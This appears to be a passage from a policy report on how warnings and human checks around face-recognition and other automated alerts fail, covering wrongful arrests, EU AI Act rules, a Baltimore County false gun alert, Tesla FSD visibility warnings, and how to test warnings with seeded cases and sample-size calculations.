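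A single search can also look like several findings when its result passes between agencies. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back the name Kimberlee Williams. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect was "recognized" as a woman already under investigation in the first. Detectives compared the pictures themselves and thought the two women looked alike. All three counties' warrants depended on that one search, and none of the counties had been told who ran it. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

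In several of these cases, evidence other than the face images would have raised doubts at once. According to Yu and Wessler, Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that pointed to someone else. A rule that requires independent evidence should therefore also require detectives to record any evidence they find against the match.

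### The European Union's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act forbids anyone from acting on a match from a *remote biometric identification* system, which identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a database, unless the match has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person they claim to be.

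The main exception to the two-person requirement covers uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This could exempt many of the most serious uses, and a shop or stadium could face a stricter rule on double checking than a police force. Article 26(10) would still bar the police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a face search of recorded footage.

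The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

The word "separately" suggests independent review, but the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first person's conclusion. Under Recital 73, which explains the rule, the operator can be one of the two people, and automatic logs of the separate checks could be sufficient. Two colleagues who glance at the same alert in turn might therefore comply. A buyer who wants the larger benefit in the table above should require blind review in the contract.

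### Detroit's rules before and after the Williams settlement

Before Detroit turned to independent evidence, its 2019 police manual required an examiner who found a lead to get written agreement from a second examiner and a supervisor. A presentation by the Detroit Police Department (2021) describes the same steps and a warning, partly in capitals, that a result is a lead, not a positive identification.

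In February 2023, Detroit police nonetheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking and held her for 11 hours. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the department blamed how officers handled the photo lineup after the facial recognition search. The sign-offs required at the time could confirm only that two faces looked alike, so they could not rule out a lookalike.

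The department responded with a directive, approved in August 2023, that required officers to get written approval from two commanding officers before making an arrest or asking for a warrant based on a face recognition lead.

The larger change came from the case of Robert Williams, whom police arrested at home in front of his family in January 2020 (Jones, *The Face of Criminality*, 2026). Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024. Under the settlement, police may no longer hold a lineup based solely on a face search, and a search plus a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant (ACLU, *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)*, 2024). The detective must document separate evidence that establishes probable cause on its own, and two supervisors must approve it. This addresses the problem that extra signatures alone did not solve, because the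 supervisors can now examine evidence other than the two faces.

The settlement also changes how police run lineups. They must use a different photograph from the one the software matched, show the photographs one at a time, and ask how confident the witness is. They may not tell the witness about the search. A new photograph helps if the resemblance came from the lighting or angle in the old one, but not if the two people really look alike. The ban on lineups without other evidence is therefore the more important protection.

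Officers must also record the quality of the probe and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database but did not come up in the search. This takes little effort and helps them judge the match. If the database holds six recent photographs of a man and only one resembles the probe, the match may be due to a chance similarity in pose or lighting. If all six rank highly, that explanation is less likely, although he could still be a lookalike. The forms go to the prosecutor in any case that leads to charges, so defence lawyers may also see them.

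A federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, four years after it dismissed the case (Acker and O'Hara, 2023, *Williams v. City of Detroit*).

### Whether the rules changed what police did

Detroit police now run far fewer facial recognition searches. Lengel (2026), in *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down*, reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. Lengel puts the fall from 2023 to 2025 at 91 per cent, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that three of the nine searches in 2025 concerned murders, three aggravated assaults and two robberies.

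The settlement probably contributed, but it can't account for the whole fall. The August 2023 directive came first, and searches were already down by about 72 per cent in 2024, when the settlement covered only half the year. The department also said publicly in March 2024 that it allowed searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion. Two of the three known wrongful arrests in Detroit, those of Robert Williams and Michael Oliver, were for theft, which is not on that list. Limiting searches to fewer types of crime could therefore prevent some errors without making any search more accurate.

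Case files are needed to tell whether each remaining search was better checked, because a lower count can't show that. Under the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), the department had 180 days to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a search produced a lead and police then made an arrest or obtained a warrant. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in April 2026 that the audit was complete. Its most useful figure would be the number of warrants based only on a search and a lineup. Because the audit covers no cases after August 2023, someone would need to repeat it on later cases to measure what the settlement changed.

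Elsewhere, written rules have often failed to stop arrests. In a letter to the state police, the ACLU of Maryland says that officers in most of the known wrongful arrests had been warned that the result was only a lead, and arrested someone anyway. According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer in Jason Killinger's case testified that such an arrest required corroboration "and there was none".

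One reason may be that officers don't see the result as only a lead. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that some officers called uncorroborated results a "100% match" or wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified the culprit. An officer who believes that will see little need for corroboration. However, we can't use known wrongful arrests to measure how often the warning works, because cases in which an officer read it and stopped don't lead to lawsuits.

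### The Osorio ruling

Courts may give "lead only" policies more force. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In his lawsuit, he alleges that department policy did not allow officers to establish identity from a face match alone. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing.

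On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective *qualified immunity*, which protects US officials from being sued personally unless they violated clearly established law.

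Meredith found good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. A judge who signs a warrant is already a second check, but can examine only what the application contains. If it leaves out the face search, the picture quality or the lack of other evidence, the judge becomes another reviewer who has seen only the first reviewer's answer.

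The ruling only allows the lawsuit to continue, and other courts don't have to follow it. An Ohio appeals court took a more permissive view in 2025 in *State v. Tolbert*, where police in a homicide case used a face match to get a search warrant for an apartment. *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant* explains that the court found no violation of the suspect's right to a truthful warrant application. The two cases involved different kinds of warrant and different claims, so they don't directly conflict. Legislatures could settle the matter more clearly. Indiana has passed a law similar to Detroit's rule, according to Yu and Wessler, and a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

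### Delay, workload and approval by habit

Requiring independent evidence adds little delay to an investigation that has already lasted weeks. Dillon was arrested more than eight months after the search, so investigators had ample time to ask where he had been. At a border desk with a target of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller, or beside a watchlist camera, a second reviewer may not be able to answer before the person has gone. In those settings, the agency could let one officer take an easily reversed step, such as asking for a document, and keep the two-person rule for detention.

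Workload depends on what goes to the second reviewer. Sending every flagged image to two people would double the 22 hours of daily review in the worked example. Sending only the matches that the first reviewer wants to act on would take much less time, but the second reviewer would then know what the first had decided. Mixing in some candidates that the first reviewer rejected would hide that decision but require extra comparisons. Careful checking is also slower and more tiring. Holstein and colleagues' participants who were offered the targeted bonus finished about 7 per cent fewer images than those paid only for right answers, and reported a higher mental load.

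Two reviewers may also each look less carefully because the other is checking too. In 2018, Dietlind Cymek found that people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less often than people who worked alone. In 2023, Cymek and colleagues asked 42 people to look for faults in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. These people found an average of 3.3 of the five faults the robot had missed, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time looking, so nobody could have detected the difference from a log of viewing times.

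Rare errors make reviewers even more likely to approve matches by habit. If 199 of every 200 matches that reach a second reviewer are correct, as with London's live alerts in 2024–25, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Their record would look almost the same as that of a colleague who examines every face, so a supervisor could tell them apart only by knowing how each handles incorrect matches.

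## Getting the warning to the person who acts, and testing that it works

A careful second check can't prevent a mistake if the person who acts never learns the result. In a police search, an analyst sees the software's screen and gives an investigator a name. The investigator describes the match to a judge, and a patrol officer who has seen none of this may make the arrest. If one of them leaves out a warning, the people who act later won't see it.

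Warnings have been lost at different points. In the Lynch case, the warning stopped with the analyst, and in the Dillon case, it was allegedly left out of both the email and the warrant application.

A warning may not survive several handovers, even if each person usually passes it on. If each person does so four times out of five, the chance that it survives three handovers is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. If the warning is part of a record that people forward whole 99 times in 100, the chance is 97 per cent. These rates are invented, but an agency could measure its own by checking which of the software's warnings reached the final case file.

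Written policies often don't cover these handovers. According to the ACLU, the Jacksonville Beach police order doesn't specify what officers must tell a judge about the technology's limits or who must review a warrant application based on a face search. The order also covers only the FACES database, so it gives officers no guidance on results from other systems.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

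In Maryland, a correction failed to reach the right person in much the same way. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while waiting with friends for a lift home from football practice. Omnilert software that checks the school's camera footage for guns flagged him as possibly armed. Allen, quoted in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, recalled that there were about eight police cars and that officers pointed guns at him.

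Omnilert's staff review alerts that meet a set threshold before school security receives them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). School officials then decide whether to involve the police. The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
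| 7:05–7:06 | Three reviewers, including a schools liaison from the police, cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The police department therefore had an employee who knew that the alert was false 17 minutes before its first officer reached the school.

The principal had received the alert only for information and did not know it had been canceled. The state's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation notice. The principal noticed it only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

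Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police.

The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while the company blamed how the bag was lit and other problems with the image. Either way, people had corrected the software's mistake within two minutes, so the armed response could have been prevented even without a better detector.

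The joint statement describes the police call as a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which mentions neither the software nor the cancellation. Officers at the school did know about the software, since WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes them doubting it. If the precinct had been required to check the alert's current status before sending a car, it would probably have caught the mistake.

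Four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. They allege that officers handcuffed and searched them, and that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The official timeline contradicts the second allegation if it means the schools had no protocols at all, because staff followed one for cancelling alerts.

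Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page from the civil rights group representing the teenagers, makes a narrower allegation that fits the timeline better. It describes gaps in how officials communicated the cancellation and acted on it. The teenagers want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

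The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, train staff twice a year, and have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that they all see the same format. Using the app is the most direct remedy for the principal's mistake, provided that it keeps the cancellation visible when someone enlarges the picture. Training is harder to rely on. Investigators were told that principals had been trained before the system went live, but could not confirm it because nobody supplied attendance logs.

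### Late warnings in Tesla cars

In a car, the person who sees the warning also has to act on it, so no colleague has to pass it on. But the warning can still come too late or be too easy to miss.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives using cameras alone while a human supervises. A check in FSD is meant to detect when conditions such as fog, dust or glare have degraded the cameras' view, and to alert the driver. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 with four reported crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis.

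In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 27 metres in a second, while the UK's Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 73 metres. An alert one second before impact is therefore of little use. Any warning has to satisfy

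time to detect + time to deliver + time to respond < time left before harm

In Baltimore County there was plenty of time, and only the delivery failed. In these crashes, the first term alone may have used up nearly all the time. A guard at a live watchlist camera also has only seconds, so a message about a blurred face has to appear with the alert, not in an end-of-shift report.

Tesla told NHTSA that a later update to the check might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests it would not have affected the other six. The company also said that limits in its data prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may be more.

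Drivers could also miss an alert that appears in time. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver watching the road may not notice the yellow message on the screen. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to the company in July, asks why Tesla made the change and requests any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms.

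The letter also lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including his claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have less reason to take a visibility warning seriously.

On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including one about every alert that drivers see. The answer about the colour and chime was still due on 12 August. NHTSA had not yet decided whether the cars have a defect, so its criticisms are preliminary.

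### What should travel with a result

The safest way to keep a warning attached to a face search result is to have the software put both in a single record that everyone forwards. The examples in this table are invented.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Current status | "Investigative lead only. Not cancelled as of 14:20." |
| Probe image and its source | "Frame from shop camera 3, cropped. Original attached." |
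| Named defects | "Face turned about 40 degrees. 30 pixels between the eyes." |
| Candidates and attempts | "Eight candidates. This person ranked second. Second search in this case." |
| Meaning of the score | "One in 100,000 pairs of strangers score this high. With 10 million images searched, expect about 100 strangers at this score or above." |
| Checks still owed | "Second examiner: not done. Whereabouts on the date: not checked." |

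Each part would have supplied information that somebody failed to ask for in an earlier case. Fargo's detectives would have learned from the source of the probe that the search had used a photo from an ID card. The explanation of the score would have made "93% match" much harder to misread. A judge would have seen from the list of checks still to be done that nobody had established where Dillon was that night.

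The status should come first, because a phone may display only the top of a message. It should also be stamped across the picture, so that someone who zooms in still sees "CANCELLED". A forwarded copy can go out of date, so the record should link to the current version, which anyone should have to open before acting.

Investigators should attach the record to a warrant application instead of retyping the result, because a summary such as "the software identified the suspect" can be accurate and still omit every caution. The record can state how many other candidates there were without including their photographs, since sending those to everyone would spread pictures of innocent people. The photographs can stay in the case file, where a defence lawyer can ask for them.

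A busy officer may also skip more of a long record. None of the experiments described so far tested a record like this, so an agency should test it as it would any other warning.

### Putting known bad inputs into normal work

Airport security already tests staff on rare events using *threat image projection*, in which an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. The screener doesn't know which images contain an artificial threat until a message reveals the test after they respond or run out of time. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied using these tests to assess individual screeners, and recommended pooling the results of many tests and using a large, representative library of threats.

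An agency could test warnings about face images in five steps:

1. Photograph consenting volunteers with the cameras the agency really uses. Include sharp pictures as well as blurred, covered and turned faces.
2. Build a test gallery of other consenting people, so that no member of the public comes under suspicion. Leave some of the volunteers out of it, which makes every candidate for them wrong.
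3. Mix the test cases into normal work at a low rate, without marking them.
4. Assign a warning design at random. The choices might be the current display, a named defect, a withheld answer and a blind second check.
5. Send each result through the usual handovers to the last person who would act. Record that person's decision, then stop the case and reveal the test.

The fifth step matters because a test that ends at the analyst's screen would miss the failures in the Dillon and Baltimore County cases. The last person should also say what was wrong with the picture. If they don't know, the warning probably didn't reach them, and the agency should fix the handover. If they know and confirm a wrong candidate anyway, the warning itself needs to be improved.

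For each design, the agency should measure the number of wrong actions, the number of correct actions that the warning prevented, and the time from image to decision. It should divide the number of wrong actions by all test cases, not just those the system answered. Otherwise a system that withheld nearly all its answers could score well even if its operators made many mistakes on the cases it didn't answer.

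Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. Testers also need a reliable way to stop a test case, since a fake gun alert that reached a patrol car could get someone hurt. For such alerts, a drill that dispatchers know about in advance is safer than a hidden test.

People miss fewer bad inputs when they see them more often, so seeding test cases may also make operators perform better than they would without them. This improvement is welcome if the agency keeps the tests running permanently. If it plans to stop them after the trial, it should seed cases at a low rate and treat the results as optimistic.

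### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose an agency hopes that a new warning will cut wrong confirmations from 33 per cent, the rate among Barragan and colleagues' volunteers for masked faces wrongly labelled "same", to 20 per cent. The number of independent decisions it needs for each design is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5 per cent, which means that a useless warning has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to make a difference. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80 per cent, which means that the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With 0.33 and 0.20, the result is 177 decisions per design.

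Trained officers might make fewer errors than the volunteers did, which would require a larger trial. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10 to 6 per cent, about the same proportional improvement, takes about 720 decisions per design. Comparing three new designs with the current one also makes it more likely that at least one will appear better by chance. Tightening the significance level to allow for this raises the original requirement from 177 decisions per design to about 237.

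These figures assume that each decision comes from a different person. Ten decisions by one careless officer reveal less than one decision each by ten officers. If every operator uses only one design, the agency should multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per operator, and ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between operators. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1.

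| Decisions per operator | Decisions needed per design | Operators needed per design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 177 |
| 10 | 337 | 34 |
| 20 | 514 | 26 |
| 50 | 1,045 | 21 |

Going from one decision per operator to ten greatly reduces the number of operators needed, but going from 20 to 50 reduces it by only five. However long the trial lasts, it needs at least 18 operators per design. A small force could share a trial with neighbouring forces, or have each operator use both designs in random order. The second option needs fewer people, but what operators learn from one design may affect how they use the other.

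Side effects can be harder to detect than the benefit. Suppose the warning makes operators reject 25 per cent of true matches instead of 20. A trial would need about 1,091 true pairs per design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, even if every decision came from a different person. If a trial with 177 pairs finds no significant increase in missed matches, the warning may still be causing operators to miss an extra one in 20 true matches.

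### What logs and instructions the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act lists the minimum that a remote biometric identification system must log:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data for searches that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Providers and users of these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Under Article 26, police must also document each search of recorded footage in the relevant police file. The EU has postponed these duties and the two-person rule until 2 December 2027.

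These minimum logs would not be enough to audit a warning. They don't have to include pictures that led to no match, so an auditor could not tell whether the system had missed someone or the picture was too poor to search. The list also omits quality scores, edits to the probe, and the warnings shown on screen.

Six months may also be too short. Police arrested Dillon more than eight months after the search, so a log kept for the minimum period would already have been deleted. A buyer should require the agency to keep the full record until the case and any appeal are over. For searches that do not lead to a case, keeping a small random sample would be enough for an audit without storing everyone's face for years.

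Article 13 requires the instructions that come with the system to state its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also explain how to interpret the output and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. But these instructions go to the agency that uses the system, and Article 13 doesn't require anyone to attach them to an individual result. An investigator who receives only an email may never see them.

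Police rules on recording results vary widely. Detroit's settlement comes closest to requiring a full result record, while Fargo's policy doesn't link each lead to its probe image. For live cameras, the College of Policing advises putting staff on a test watchlist. This is already a form of seeded test, but it measures whether the software finds people, not what officers do next.

### What an auditor should ask to see

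NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a useful model for auditors because it covers every step from a degraded camera to a human response. The table adapts some of the letter's questions to face recognition.

| NHTSA asked Tesla for | An auditor of face recognition could ask for |
|---|---|
| Visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise | Image defects that the input check misses |
| Time from the first sign of poor visibility to detection, and from detection to the alert | Time from capture to the warning, and from the warning to the person who acts |
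| Counts of correct and false detections, and the threshold | The same counts, on pictures from the agency's own cameras |
| Reasons and tests behind each change to the alerts | A dated history of every change to a warning's wording, colour, sound or threshold |
| Whether drivers can dismiss or turn off an alert | Who can dismiss a warning, and how often they do |
| Every visibility alert on a drive that ended in a crash, including alerts not shown to the driver | Every warning the system produced before a known wrong match, and who saw it |
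| Evidence of what drivers believe the system can do | Results of testing staff on real messages, set beside the supplier's sales claims |

A system may record that its input was poor without alerting the driver or anyone else who could act on it. An auditor who looks only at the software's log could then conclude that the warning worked.

To find out whether warnings reach the person who acts, the auditor should trace a random sample of arrests, stops or refusals back to the original image, comparing what the sender had with what the recipient received at every handover. Starting from known mistakes would show how warnings get lost, but not how often. A second random sample, of searches that led to no action, would show whether warnings had also caused staff to abandon good leads.

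If the auditor checks 30 randomly chosen files that should contain a warning and finds it in every one, warnings could still be missing from up to about 10 per cent of all such files, by the 3/n rule used earlier for false alerts. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 300 files, again with none missing a warning.
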